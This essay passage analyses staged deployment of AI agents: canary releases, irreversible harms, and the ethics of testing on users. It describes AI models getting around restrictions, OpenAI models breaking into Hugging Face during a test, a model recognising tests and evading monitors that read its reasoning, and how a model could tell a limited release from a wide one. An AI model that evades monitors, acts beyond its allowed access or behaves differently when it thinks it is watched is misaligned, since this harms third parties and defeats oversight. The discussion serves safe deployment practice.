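In ordinary software, a fix can remove the cause of a fault, as Anthropic's code correction did for the idle-session bug. A language model has no single line that an engineer can correct to stop it ignoring a restriction. The developer can measure how often the model tries to get around restrictions, as well as how often it succeeds, in kinds of incident kept out of training. If attempts fall in those cases too, that is some evidence that the underlying tendency has changed. A model that hides its attempts would still pass this test, so the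 developer should check its actions as well as its written reasoning.

An incomplete repair can still be useful if several safeguards have to fail before anyone is harmed. This is a good reason to continue with a model whose worst likely mistake is small and easy to reverse, but it becomes a weaker reason as the possible harm grows, particularly if all the safeguards depend on the same monitor.

### Harm before anyone can respond

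Staged deployment assumes that the first failures will be small enough to learn from, but an agent can break that assumption with one action. OpenAI quickly withdrew its model's submission on GitHub, but other people had already seen it, and six record-setting entries later cited it, including one by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the submission had exposed a password or a private file instead of a useful idea, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

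Serious harm can also happen before the first stage of release. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the intrusion a week later, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Limiting the number of users couldn't have prevented this, because the models weren't working for users.

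A small early release, or canary, doesn't necessarily give a warning before irreversible harm. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in any session. The chance of a disaster is 2% in a canary of 20,000 sessions and 86% in a full release of two million. The canary is much safer, but 98% of the time it will end without a disaster, and the developer may then go ahead with the full release. If the chance per session is one in a thousand, the disaster will almost certainly happen during the canary.

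The developer therefore needs to learn from near misses, such as attempts that a safeguard blocks. It can also limit what the agent can do at first by removing internet access or replacing real accounts with copies. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, and monitors whole runs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

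These measures answer much of the objection, but they make the first stage less realistic. Testing an agent without internet access can't show how it would misuse the internet. The developer should restore one permission at a time and treat each as a new stage, even if the number of users stays the same. If even a single failure would be intolerable, the developer has to establish that the agent can't cause one before giving anyone access.

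### Good behaviour until access is wide

A model might also behave well while few people use it and badly later. It could do this deliberately if it recognised the trial. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

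A random canary offers some protection against a model that behaves differently during a limited release, because the canary's users send the same kinds of requests as everyone else. A model can't normally tell from one person's question whether 1% or 100% of users have access. It can more easily recognise a stage made up of employees, since the company's name and code may appear throughout its input. A model that can search the web might also read about its own release. The developer could test whether such clues change the model's behaviour by running it in a sealed environment with false signs of a wide release.

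None of these cases shows a model waiting for wide access before misbehaving. But a limited release that finds no problems wouldn't rule this out, and adding users wouldn't help if the model can recognise the stage of deployment. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring after full release and be able to roll the model back. That is a reasonable response to reversible harms, but it doesn't address a single harm that can't be undone.

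A model's failures can also increase without the model intending it, because wide access brings in people who share ways around its safeguards and companies that connect it to new tools. The developer should therefore compare failure rates again after each expansion of access, even if every earlier stage went well.

### Users as test subjects

People who pay for a product may not expect to help test it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Anthropic's head of growth had described a separate change to its plans as a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought it deceptive to publish test results that relied on one system prompt and then change the prompt without telling users.

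Releasing every change to everyone at once wouldn't solve this, because all users would be the first to try each version and the developer would have no control group for checking whether it was harming them. A small stage exposes fewer people and can end sooner. These are reasons to keep the trial small, but they don't justify keeping it secret.

People who know they have a new version may look harder for faults, which could affect the result. The developer can instead tell both groups in advance that they may receive either version, and publish the details afterwards. People doing important work should be able to stay on the old version. Anthropic announced inside the program that it was changing the default reasoning effort, and let users reverse the change, but most kept the default. Developers are therefore still responsible for choosing a good default, even if they announce the change.

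The developer can also compensate users for a bad release. Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers after the Claude Code faults, but that couldn't give back the time users had spent correcting the assistant's work.

Users' consent doesn't cover everyone an agent can affect. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, and a colleague whose files an agent deletes may never have used the product. The developer can ask volunteers to risk their own work, but it has to protect other people by limiting what the agent can access.
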